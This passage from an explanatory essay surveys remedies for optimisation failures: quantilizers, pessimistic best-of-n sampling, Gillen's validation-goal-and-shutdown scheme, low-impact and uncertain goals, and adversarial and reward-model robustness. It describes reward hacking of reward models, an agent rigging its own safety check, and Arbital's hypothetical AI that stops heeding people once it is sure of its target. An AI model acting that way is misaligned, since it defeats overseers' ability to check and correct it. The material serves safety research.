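Moving from the third row to the last raises the average score by about half but multiplies the possible risk by a hundred. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares adjusting q to turning a knob that seems to improve performance but also increases the risk, until the system fails, possibly without warning.

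Taylor proved that no method can achieve a higher expected score than a quantilizer while guaranteeing the same limit on expected harm, whichever options are harmful. Since any option could be harmful, a method can guarantee this limit only by making no option more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. A quantilizer raises the probability of the highest-scoring options by that full factor.

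### What the bound assumes about ordinary options

The bound is a multiple of the risk already present in γ. If γ describes what human traders do, and human traders occasionally cause a crash, a quantilizer with q = 1 percent could cause crashes up to a hundred times as often. The designers have to know that ordinary options are safe on average, though they don't have to trust any particular one.

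Hidden benefits can mask hidden costs. Suppose 99 percent of ordinary recipes have a hidden benefit worth 1, and the other 1 percent have a hidden cost of 99. These effects cancel out on average, so γ looks harmless. But if the costly recipes have the highest scores, a quantilizer with q = 1 percent picks only those and loses 99 every time. The bound still holds, because it counts only the costs, which average 0.99, and multiplies that average by 100 to give 99. Carey shows that if hidden benefits and costs can both be arbitrarily large, only exact imitation of the ordinary options, with q = 100 percent, has any guarantee.

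Risk accumulates when decisions are repeated, and MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. If each meal carries a 1 percent risk of illness, the chance of at least one illness in a hundred independent meals is about 63 percent. The risk can grow much more if the harm depends on a combination of choices. If a robot makes three choices for each meal and quantilizes each one separately with q = 1 percent, a given combination can become a million (100³) times as likely. A poisonous mixture that cooks produce once in a million meals could then appear in every meal.

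The same limit applies to benefits as to harms. If one in a billion ordinary research plans would cure a disease, a quantilizer with q = 1 percent chooses such a plan with a probability of at most one in ten million. The wiki entry *Mild optimization* raises this problem for good long-term outcomes, which may be very unlikely if things continue as normal. Quantilizers therefore suit tasks in which good options are fairly common and harmful ones are much rarer.

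The third cauldron patch failed partly because a satisficer may hand its task to a maximiser. MIRI argues that a quantilizer is less likely to do this, provided that doing so is improbable under γ. That condition would not hold if γ described the work of software engineers, for whom building a program that maximises something is normal. According to *Embedded Agency*, a quantilizer also has no special reason to remain one when it improves itself or builds other agents.

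Carey tested quantilizers on three games in which the score was a poor guide to the real aim. In one, a car had to reach a finish line, but its score depended on how far to the right it was. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forwards, but its score depended on how far it leaned. The third was a pinball game in which a player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned from the top-scoring fraction of games that people had played. In all three games, agents trained to maximise the score scored well but did badly at the real aim, and the quantilizers did better at it.

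Quantilizers beat plain imitation in only one of the three games. In the hopping game, a quantilizer with q = 1 percent did much better than an agent that imitated all the human games, but larger values of q brought little improvement. In the other two, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theory gave a guarantee only for pinball. Carey points out that the quantilizers learned from only a sample of human play, and that a neural network can only approximate the distribution it should follow.

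### When the best of N answers is too good to be true

Language models already have a natural base distribution, the distribution of answers they would write without any selection. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use it to work out when best-of-n sampling fails and what could replace it. Let γ now be this distribution, with U and V both between 0 and 1. Let ε² be the average of (U − V)² over answers drawn from γ, so that ε measures the reward model's typical error.

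The result also depends on coverage, which describes how well the ordinary answers represent the good ones. If G is the distribution of answers from an ideal system, the coverage coefficient is

$$C=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim G}\!\left[\frac{G(x)}{\gamma(x)}\right],$$

the average factor by which the ideal system makes its own answers more likely. For example, if the model answers a question correctly 2 percent of the time, and the ideal system gives those same correct answers in the same proportions, C is 50. A high C means that the model rarely writes what we want. Huang and colleagues prove that no method, however much computation it uses, can guarantee a loss below about ¼√(Cε²) compared with the ideal system.

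For the best of N answers, they show that the loss is at most about

$$\frac{C\log(1/\varepsilon)}{N}+\sqrt{N\varepsilon^{2}},$$

leaving out constant factors. The first term shrinks as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term grows because best-of-n can make an answer up to N times as likely. The average squared error on the chosen answers can therefore reach Nε². With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the formula falls to about 0.31 near N = 440 and is back at 1 by N = 10,000, where it guarantees nothing.

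That is only an upper limit, but Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss grows like the square root of N. In practice, nobody may know where the decline begins, especially as it can differ between questions. Even the best choice of N can fall short of what is possible. For any N, there are cases with good coverage in which the loss is of order ε^(2/3), whereas a better method could achieve order ε. If ε is 0.001, those losses are roughly 0.01 and 0.001.

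Best-of-n does much better if coverage is good everywhere, not only on average. Suppose 99.9 percent of the ideal system's answers are about equally common in the model's ordinary output, and the other 0.1 percent are 1,000 times rarer there. The average factor, C, is only about 2, but the largest is 1,000. Best-of-n needs a very large N to find the rare answers, and a larger N also makes it more likely to select an answer that the reward model overrates. If the largest factor is small, a well-chosen N comes close to the best possible result.

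### A more pessimistic sampler

The remedy that Huang and colleagues propose separates the number of candidates from the strength of selection. They call it inference-time pessimism, and it multiplies the ordinary probability of each answer by a weight

$$w(x)=\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{U(x)-\lambda}{\beta}\right).$$

The developer chooses β (beta), which sets how cautious the sampler is. The program then finds the cut-off λ (lambda) that makes the average weight over ordinary answers equal to 1. Answers that score below λ are never chosen, and above λ the weight rises linearly with the score.

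Suppose 90 percent of a model's answers score 0, 9 percent score 0.5 and 1 percent score 1. With β = 0.05, the cut-off is also 0.05 and the weights are 0, 9 and 19. The pessimistic sampler therefore picks an answer scoring 0.5 81 percent of the time (9 × 9 percent) and a top-scoring one 19 percent of the time. If the top-scoring answers are exploits, best-of-n picks one 63 percent of the time with 100 candidates and almost always with 1,000. The pessimistic sampler's rate stays at about 19 percent once it has enough candidates to work properly. If the top-scoring answers are actually excellent, it still usually fails to pick one. A quantilizer with q = 10 percent would pick a top-scoring answer 10 percent of the time, because it ignores differences in score within the group it keeps.

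To draw from this distribution, the program generates N answers and uses their scores to estimate λ. It then goes through the answers one at a time and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. It returns the first one it accepts, or an extra, unselected answer if it accepts none. The loss is at most about

$$\sqrt{C\varepsilon^{2}}+\beta C+\frac{\varepsilon^{2}}{\beta}.$$

The second term is the loss from too much caution, and the third is the loss from too little. Setting β = ε/√C balances them, and the total is then within a constant factor of the best that any method can guarantee. N doesn't appear in the formula, so once N passes a certain minimum, extra candidates can't push the loss above this limit. Performance can still fall as N grows if it starts out better than the guarantee. Developers usually don't know C or ε, so they have to find a good β by trial and error.

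A KL penalty, the usual restraint in reinforcement learning, is much looser than the pessimistic sampler. With β = 0.05, it can allow an answer's probability to rise by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million, compared with about 20 for the sampler.

Huang and colleagues compared the two samplers on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions in mathematics and chemistry (MMLU) and harder mathematics problems (MATH). They used four reward models of different sizes. Best-of-n had 8,192 candidates for each question. These are the percentage gains in accuracy over the unassisted language model, Phi-3-Mini:

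| Test and sampler | 1.4 billion parameters | 2 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, pessimistic | 0.9 | 5.6 | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| GSM8K, best-of-n | −5.6 | 4.1 | 12.1 | 13.1 |
| MMLU, pessimistic | −0.7 | 14.3 | 24.5 | 21.1 |
| MMLU, best-of-n | −5.6 | 7.6 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| MATH, pessimistic | 3.4 | 18.4 | 41.5 | 26.7 |
| MATH, best-of-n | 3.3 | 15.4 | 41.7 | 21.7 |

The pessimistic sampler did better than best-of-n in eight of the twelve comparisons, and where it did worse, the difference was less than one percentage point. Its clearest success was on GSM8K with the smallest reward model, where best-of-n did worse than the language model alone. Many of the other differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also used the best β for the pessimistic sampler but a fixed N for best-of-n, so it doesn't show that pessimism beats best-of-n with a well-chosen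 N. Huang and colleagues suspect that these tests suit best-of-n, because each answer is either right or wrong, which makes the two kinds of coverage the same.

Robots that choose among candidate actions have a similar problem. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that as the number of candidates grows, the predicted scores of the selected actions are increasingly too high. The researchers tried spreading the choice over several high-scoring actions, so that a single overestimate would not determine the robot's action.

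### Checking a plan against goals held back

Gillen compares quantilizers to regularisation, which stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. His own proposal in *Detect Goodhart and shut down* copies another machine learning precaution, the validation set. Developers hold back some data during training and test the model on it afterwards. If the model does well on the held-back data, it probably hasn't just exploited quirks in the training data.

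A goal such as "bring me some coffee" has no spare data to hold back, so Gillen's method starts with many overlapping descriptions of the desired result. These can cover the outcome, the kind of plan that should produce it, and its later consequences. The developers divide the descriptions into a target goal and a validation goal. For the coffee, the target is that the user has hot coffee on the desk in five minutes. The validation goal includes normal use of energy and water, no loud noises, and no change in the number of people in the house. The planner is given only the target goal. If its plan also meets the validation goal, that is good evidence the plan is sensible, because the planner wasn't optimizing for that goal. If the plan fails validation, the target is unsafe and someone has to rework it.

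The restaurant owner could ask for the highest burrito score and check the resulting plan against a requirement the optimizer hasn't seen, that the stock of beans goes down. A wax burrito uses no beans, so it would fail even though she had never thought of wax. The check becomes less reliable if she keeps adjusting the target until some plan passes, because that amounts to training on the validation set. If each bad plan independently has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, there is about a 64 percent chance that at least one of twenty will pass.

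Steven Byrnes saw no structural difference between a clever solution and a loophole, and objected that a system that reliably blocks loopholes will also block some good ideas. He thought this might be acceptable. Gillen maintained that the two differ, and replied that his scheme can usually avoid blocking good ideas. If the validation goal contains only things that people really want, a good plan will pass however strange it is.

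Byrnes then distinguished requirements that people want for their own sake from guesses about what a solution will look like. He had no objection to holding back requirements that seem redundant, especially if a failed check has consequences, such as firing whoever wrote the target. He objected to the guesses, including some in Gillen's coffee list. The list requires the planner to use the kitchen kettle and the coffee grounds in the cupboard, which would rule out a good cup from a neighbour. Gillen agreed that his post might have relied too much on such expectations, but noted that he also wants some of the things he expects, such as coffee-making being quiet.

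A more serious weakness, which Gillen acknowledges, is that a planner with information about the check will look for a plan that gets past it. The validation goal then becomes part of the target, with gaps of its own, and passing the check is no longer good evidence.

Gillen proposes giving the agent a reason to test its target honestly. Its goal becomes "if the target is correctly specified, pursue it, and otherwise shut down". To check this, the agent simulates a planner that has only the target and believes that its plan will go ahead without a check. It then tests the simulated plan against the validation goal. Gillen would also make shutting down worth more than succeeding, so that an agent that rigs the test would rig it in favour of shutting down.

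One reader asked why an agent that can influence the test wouldn't do so. Gillen compared it to a patient who could tamper with a medical test but doesn't, because the patient needs to know the result. The reader answered that patients need the truth because of what they already want, and that an agent would need it only if it already wanted what humans want, which nobody can assume. Gillen replied that the conditional goal gives the agent that need by design, even if the target is badly specified. It is unclear whether anyone could install such a goal, since developers would have to understand the AI well enough to modify its goal directly and keep any hint of the check from the simulated planner.

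### Low-impact goals

A low-impact agent tries to avoid bad side effects by avoiding large ones. In one version, which Arbital's *Low impact* describes, the designers compare the outcome o(π) of each policy π with the outcome o(π₀) of doing nothing. They subtract a penalty for the expected distance d between the two:

$$U(\pi)-\mu\,\mathbb{E}\big[d\big(o(\pi),\,o(\pi_0)\big)\big].$$

Here μ (mu) sets how much the distance matters. Proponents hope that "large" is much easier to define than "bad", so that nobody has to list everything worth protecting. An agent designed this way should fill the cauldron without flooding the workshop.

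The impact penalty is itself a quantity that the agent minimises, so edge instantiation can affect it too. An agent that cures cancer with as little impact as possible might kill enough people to keep the death rate unchanged, or try to freeze the rest of the world in place. In a chaotic system such as the weather, even a small action eventually alters almost everything, so the penalty may be about the same for every plan and no longer influence the choice. The designers also want some effects, such as patients noticing that they are well, and not others, such as the cure multiplying and consuming the biosphere. According to Arbital, a measure of the impact's size alone probably cannot distinguish the two.

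*Mild optimization* recommends combining a low-impact goal with a limit on effort, so that the agent stops trying to reduce its impact once it reaches a reasonable level. This would make the agent less likely to exploit flaws in the measure of impact, but it would not prevent small failures. A wax burrito changes the world about as little as a real one, so a low-impact goal gives the robot no reason to make a real one.

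## Remedies built for the other three failures

Limiting the search leaves the goal and the learned concept as faulty as before. People who work on specification error, distributional shift and adversarial attack try to remove those faults instead. If they succeeded completely, the highest-scoring option would also be a good one, and the robot could search without limits. Partial success is harder to judge, because a search may find whatever faults remain.

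### Goals that mention everything people value

The obvious repair for a wrong goal is to add what it left out. Designers who did this until nothing was missing would have what Arbital calls a full-coverage goal. An AI that maximises only human safety would drive human freedom to zero, but one with a full-coverage goal would also count the loss of freedom and of anything else people value. Russell's remark about unconstrained variables would then apply only to things that nobody cares about.

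The recommendation website in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model gives an idea of the gain. The best possible V there was 20, and optimising only two of the four features gave 14.1. Suppose the designers include all four features but mistakenly give revenue double weight. The search then ends with revenue at about 7.6 and the others at about 3.8, so V is about 18.9. Even if revenue has five times its proper weight, V is about 15.1. Wrong weights do little harm here because each further increase in a feature takes more resources than the last.

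According to Arbital, partial coverage is probably not worth much for very capable AIs, and small increases in care would probably make the outcome hardly any less destructive. In the website example, adding a third feature raises V from 14.1 to 17.3, so the extra effort is worthwhile. Arbital's pessimism makes more sense if some features are indispensable, since a world without oxygen, for example, is worthless to us however good the rest of it is.

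A complete list doesn't help if the system misjudges the features on it. The restaurant owner could add terms for taste and nourishment, but the robot would have to learn both from examples, and its search would favour recipes whose taste and nourishment it overrates. A complete list can prevent the flooded workshop but not a false positive such as the wax burrito.

### Goals that the system treats as uncertain

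Since nobody can list everything, some researchers would have the AI treat its goal as something it is still learning about. Arbital analyses this idea with three quantities. V is still people's true values. T is the formal target that the designers give the AI, which they hope means V. U is the AI's current estimate of T. The error in the estimate then has two parts:

$$U-V=(U-T)+(T-V).$$

The first part comes from the AI's ignorance of its target and tends to shrink as the AI learns. The second comes from the designers' mistakes in defining that target, T, and doesn't shrink, because everything the AI learns is about T.

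While the AI is unsure about T, it can be cautious. Suppose the kitchen robot subtracts the standard deviation of each estimate from the estimate. It rates an ordinary burrito at 8, give or take 1, and the wax burrito at 10, give or take 4. The cautious scores are 7 and 6, so it cooks the ordinary one. But if the robot also rates an inedible third recipe at 9.5, give or take 0.5, that recipe's cautious score is 9, and the robot cooks it instead. This kind of caution doesn't protect against a bad recipe that the robot is wrongly confident is good.

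A strong search tends to find options like the third recipe, for the same reason that it defeats the statistical remedy for the optimizer's curse. Arbital describes two ways the AI's uncertainty can fail as a warning. The AI may underestimate how far U could be from T, or it may know T very precisely in a region where T is far from V. In the second case, even a perfect estimate of its own uncertainty gives no warning.

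Arbital illustrates the second possibility with an AI whose designers define human values in terms of human brains. While the AI knows little about brains, it treats people's behaviour as evidence about its target, T, so it listens when they warn it not to kill the cat. Later, it scans a brain with advanced technology and learns that T is giving people heroin, because that is what brains "maximally want" under the designers' definition. People shout at it to stop, but it already knows T and no longer learns anything about it from their behaviour. The definition was wrong from the start, and only the AI's ignorance had kept it from giving people heroin earlier.

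Designers could try to keep the AI permanently unsure by giving it a target it can never fully learn. But if no evidence can resolve the uncertainty, shouting at the AI can't either, so it again has no reason to listen. The AI could instead consider a very broad range of possible values, including something close to V, and avoid whatever would be terrible under any of them. Arbital warns that an AI this cautious might never act. Its programmers might then switch off the caution in cases that seem safe, and the AI's search would find the mistakes in their idea of a safe case.

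*All I know is Goodhart* argues, more hopefully, that using all our known uncertainties can reduce or even remove the effect of Goodhart's law. The burrito example is consistent with this, since the robot's known uncertainty did eliminate the wax. The dispute is about errors that nobody knows to look for. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) confirms that heavy-tailed errors are the dangerous ones. Goal uncertainty may therefore be enough if the remaining gap between T and V is small everywhere, but the heroin example assumes that the gap is enormous in one place.

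### Broader training data

The main remedy for distributional shift is to train on more varied cases. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, measured its effect on 36 image models. They altered pictures in six ways, for example by adding noise or laying geometric patterns over them, and counted how often a model that had been right became wrong. For a model trained on N images, the failure rate in percent was roughly

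$$55.5-3.16\,\log_{10}N.$$

The predicted failure rate falls from about 36 percent for the smallest training set, with 1.2 million images, to about 23 percent for the largest, with 22 billion. That is a modest drop for 18,000 times as much data, and some of it may be due to model size, since the larger datasets tended to be used with larger models. The choice of images also mattered. The best model, from a family called DINOv2 that learned from carefully selected images, failed 10.3 percent of the time, slightly less often than models trained on about 155 times as many images.

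Aouad and colleagues' law for reward models predicts similarly slow gains against a search for the highest score. The owner still can't add the wax burrito to her examples until a search has found it.

### When an extreme option looks unfamiliar

A detector of unfamiliar inputs compares each new item with the training data and raises an alarm if the item is too different. The system can then abstain, either by declining to judge the item or by asking a person. A detector that measures colour would flag the spinach tortillas and keep the owner from losing many good burritos.

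It is tempting to assume that an extreme option will always set off the alarm. Suppose the detector takes 100 measurements of each burrito. Across real burritos, each measurement varies independently and normally, and we scale it to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The detector adds up the squares of the measurements,

$$d^{2}=\sum_{i=1}^{100} z_i^{2},$$

where z₁ to z₁₀₀ are the scaled measurements. For 99 percent of real burritos, d² is between about 67 and 140, because every burrito is unusual in some respects. A perfectly regular wax burrito, exactly average on every measurement, has a d² of 0. A detector that raises an alarm only when d² is large will rate it the most familiar burrito possible. One that also raises an alarm when d² is far too small will catch it easily.

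Detection also depends on which part of the process the detector examines. In the flooded workshop, a plan to build hundreds of subagents would look abnormal even though a picture of the full cauldron would look normal. The gibberish that fooled Zhang and colleagues' reward models is strange to any reader, so a detector trained on ordinary prose should have a good chance of catching it.

Other overrated answers look ordinary. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) builds a test from 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and a flawed one. For the 784 pairs about law, policy and compliance, two lawyers prepared the good answers. A language model then rewrote each one with a single flaw, such as a fake authority or a missing caveat, while keeping its length and structure. The flawed answers were on average only 1 percent longer. Eight reward models preferred the good answer in between 68 and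 84 percent of the test pairs. One of them preferred it in only 21 percent of the pairs where the flawed answer lacked necessary caveats. A detector that looks for strange text would find little in such answers.

What the system does after an alarm can matter more than the detector's accuracy. Suppose 1,000 bad recipes outscore every good one, and the detector misses each bad recipe with a probability of 1 percent. If the robot stops and calls the owner at the first alarm, it serves something bad 1 percent of the time. If it instead tries its next-best recipe after each alarm, it almost always ends up serving a bad one that the detector missed.

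### Defences against attackers

A commenter on Arbital's article about Goodhart's curse offers a reason to hope that defences against attackers would also help with edge instantiation. The commenter suspects that an AI optimising a friend's values rather than your own would do fairly well, perhaps because friends have learned similar features of the world and only weigh them differently. The website with the wrong weights behaved like this. If the guess is right, much of the problem is getting AI systems to learn features similar to human ones, which adversarial training might do.

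In adversarial training, developers attack the model while they train it. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, write the aim as

$$\min_{w}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}L(x',y;w)\right],$$

where w stands for the model's parameters, y is the correct label and L is the loss. The inner step looks for the small change to picture x that causes the most trouble. The outer step adjusts the model to get the changed picture right. Their best models of this kind withstood changes of up to 4/255 on more than 60 percent of test images.

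A robustness figure is only as reliable as the attack used to measure it. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) warn in *RobustBench* that researchers often overestimate robustness because they test it badly, and recommend a standard set of several attacks.

Certified robustness replaces the test with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the verdict. One method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, and the winning answer has a probability of at least p, no change shorter than

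$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, r is about 1.16. The attack that hid the cat in a 65,536-pixel photograph changed every pixel by 1/255, a length of about 1.00, so this certificate would rule it out. But two photographs whose pixels typically differ by 0.2 are about 51 apart, far outside the guarantee. An unconstrained search can easily go that far.

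The owner can also limit what attackers can change, for instance by locking the kitchen door. This stops the prankster but doesn't limit the robot's own search, which uses whatever is in the storeroom, so she has to lock up the wax as well.

### From crafted changes to natural ones

If adversarial training taught models to see as people do, it should also help with unaltered pictures. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested this under 213 conditions on 204 models that classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories.

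More accurate models usually do better on new photographs too, so a fair test has to allow for accuracy. Taori and colleagues defined a model's effective robustness as

$$\rho=\mathrm{acc}_2-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1).$$

Here acc₁ is the model's accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test, and β(acc₁) is the accuracy on the shifted test that an ordinary model with the same acc₁ would typically reach.

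On ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected by ImageNet's original method, effective robustness had almost no correlation with robustness against attacks (−0.05). Training on much more data was the only approach that helped with several natural shifts, but it didn't help reliably. One model trained on 300 times the usual data had an effective robustness of −0.23 percentage points.

There were two partial exceptions. Adversarially trained models coped better than expected with slight differences between neighbouring video frames, with an average ρ of 6.7 points on one set of videos and 4.9 on another. But they were less accurate to begin with, so ordinary models often still got more frames right. The other exception was ImageNet-R, a set of art, cartoons and other renditions of familiar objects, where one adversarially trained model gained 5.7 points over its ordinary counterpart.

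Later studies have mostly found the same pattern. In their comparison of 55 models, Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a common design, ResNet50, with and without attacks. These are its accuracies in percent:

| Test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard photographs | 75.9 | 66.1 |
| New photographs (ImageNetV2) | 63.3 | 53.0 |
| Unusual angles and backgrounds (ObjectNet) | 17.9 | 9.1 |
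| Sketches | 23.0 | 21.8 |
| Art and cartoons (ImageNet-R) | 35.4 | 40.3 |
| Photographs with altered textures | 7.4 | 13.2 |

Adversarial training made the model rely more on shape, as people do. That helps when an artist has changed the texture of an object, but not when the object is upside down on a bed. Sharing some features with human vision was therefore not enough to make the model reliable in general.

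Resistance to attack also weakens when conditions change. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined 706 models trained to resist attacks. One of the best, tested on small photographs, gave the right answer under attack 70.7 percent of the time. Its accuracy under attack fell to 44.4 percent when the photographs came from other sources or were degraded by blur, fog or similar effects, and to 35.8 percent when the photographs were the original ones but the kinds of attack were not used in its training. An edge case is closer to an unfamiliar attack, because nobody knows in advance what kind of error the search will find.

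The weakness persists in newer systems. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, after adversarial fine-tuning. The fine-tuned versions scored 34.17 percent on unaltered photographs that had fooled earlier classifiers, and 31.6 percent on objects with misleading labels stuck to them. Ordinary CLIP scored higher on both.

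Robustness seems to carry over between similar changes. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned three models on pictures covered by geometric patterns. The models learned to cope with patterns in other shapes, but not in other colours. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes training against the worst natural variation that a program can generate, such as snow. Models trained on light snow also improved on heavier snow, which is encouraging when the type of change is known in advance.

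### Maximising the score of a toughened classifier

None of those comparisons tested a search for the highest score. Other work tested this by starting with a picture and adjusting its pixels to raise the classifier's score for a class such as "dog" as far as possible. This is very close to edge instantiation, with the classifier's score as U.

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) note in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* that with an ordinary classifier, the search generally produces a grainy version of the original picture. Tiny changes spread over thousands of pixels raise the score, so the picture doesn't have to look like a dog. Santurkar and colleagues reported in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019) that with adversarially trained classifiers, the search produced pictures that people could recognise as the target class. Training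 had removed the gain from tiny changes, so the search had to make large ones, and the large changes that raised the score were features such as ears and fur. Kaur and colleagues found the same effect with randomised smoothing.

*Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) uses a robust classifier to steer an image generator, because an ordinary classifier would steer it toward imperceptible, meaningless changes.

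This is the best evidence that a defence against attackers can also improve what a search finds. But recognisable pictures don't prove that a classifier is secure. *Adversarially robust segmentation models learn perceptually-aligned gradients* (2022) describes an experiment in which training against a weak attacker gave models little or no protection, yet the changes that raised their scores still looked meaningful to people. The reason for the link remains unclear. A recognisable dog is also a low standard, because a result can be recognisable and still be unwanted, as the burrito with nine layers of tortilla was.

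### Repairing reward models

For language models, a reward model that is harder to exploit may delay overoptimisation, the point at which the score keeps rising but the intended value falls. One approach is an ensemble, in which several reward models score each answer and the system uses, for example, the lowest score. If each of five models has a 10 percent chance of overrating a given bad answer, and their errors are independent, all five will overrate it only once in 100,000 cases. A search through a million bad answers would still find about ten that all five overrate, and adding models that share the same error doesn't help.

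Zhang and colleagues note that reward models trained on the same data can behave very differently on unfamiliar inputs, so disagreement between them can serve as a warning. They describe Adv-RM, a 2025 method that uses this disagreement to attack a reward model. It trains a language model to write answers that the target model scores highly but other reward models don't. Ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", in the words of the title of an earlier study cited by Liu, Bo and colleagues.

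Developers can also train a reward model on flawed answers that have fooled such models, which is a simple form of adversarial training. Liu, Bo and colleagues tried this on their eight reward models, using some of their pairs of good and flawed answers for training and others for testing. They focused on the three or four kinds of flaw that each model handled worst. With the better of two training mixtures, the share of pairs in which each model preferred the good answer rose by 2 to 17 percentage points.

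Their own method, HARVE, edits the reward model without retraining it. The model turns each answer into a long list of numbers h and computes its score as

$$r=w^{\top}h,$$

where w is a list of weights. The researchers took the pairs that had fooled the model and calculated, for each kind of flaw, the average difference in h between the flawed answer and the good one. These differences are directions along which the score rises for bad reasons. If P is the projection onto those directions, the new weights are

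$$w_{\text{new}}=w-\alpha P w.$$

With α = 1, moving along those directions no longer changes the score. The researchers chose an α between 1.1 and 2.5 for each model, so moves that used to raise the score now lower it, either slightly or strongly.

The paper reports that editing raised the reward models' preference for good answers on the targeted flaws by 21.1 points on average, 13.7 points more than retraining did. Averaging the paper's results for the individual models gives higher figures, about 24 and 17 points. On the other kinds of flaw, five of the models improved and three got worse, by up to 1.9 points.

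These gains were measured on fixed pairs of answers. Liu, Bo and colleagues did not use the edited models in reinforcement learning or to choose among many candidates, so their results don't show whether overoptimisation would begin later. The edit removes three or four directions from a space with a thousand or more, and a new search can still use the rest. The edit certainly corrects the ranking of ordinary-looking answers, which makes it a remedy for specification error in the reward model.

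### Remedies against the four failures

The verdicts in this table apply to each remedy used alone. The verdicts on attacks and natural shifts are based largely on the image experiments, while most of the others are inferred from the arguments and examples above.

| Remedy | Specification error | Distributional shift | Adversarial attack | Edge instantiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-coverage goal | Helps: adds missing requirements | Does not help: new cases can still mislead the system | Does not help: plaster can still pass for filling | Helps in part: prevents extreme genuine members, not false positives |
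| Goal uncertainty | Helps in part: people can correct the AI while it is unsure | Helps in part: the AI can ask about cases it knows are doubtful | Does not help: attackers can use cases where the AI is wrongly certain | Helps in part: a strong search finds the same cases |
| Broader training data | Does not help: more examples of a wrong goal still teach it | Helps in part: the most reliable gain for images, but small | Helps in part: failures fall slowly as data grows | Helps in part: the achievable gain grows slowly |
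| Detection and abstention | Does not help: the bad option is often ordinary | Helps in part: notices green tortillas, not spoiled beans that look normal | Helps in part: attackers can choose familiar-looking inputs | Helps in part: catches strange options if the system then stops |
| Adversarial training | Does not help: the goal stays the same | Helps in part: better on art, worse on most other shifts | Helps: mainly against attacks like those in training | Helps in part: maximising the score gives recognisable images |
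| Certified robustness | Does not help: the goal stays the same | Does not help: most natural changes are too large | Helps: a guarantee against small changes | Helps in part: smoothing gives recognisable images, but the guarantee doesn't reach them |
| Limits on what attackers can change | Does not help: no attacker | Does not help: no attacker | Helps: removes the opportunity | Does not help: the system's own options stay the same |
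| Ensemble of reward models | Does not help: all learn the same wrong goal | Helps in part: disagreement gives a warning | Helps in part: the attacker must fool every model | Helps in part: shared errors remain |
| Editing a reward model | Helps in part: corrects known errors about ordinary answers | Untested: the edit used known flaws, not a changed world | Untested: the flawed answers were fixed in advance | Untested: no search used the edited models |
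| Limiting the search, as quantilizers do | Does not help: ordinary options can still be wrong | Does not help: the robot still rejects green burritos | Does not help: the attacker does the selecting | Helps: limits the harm if ordinary options are safe |
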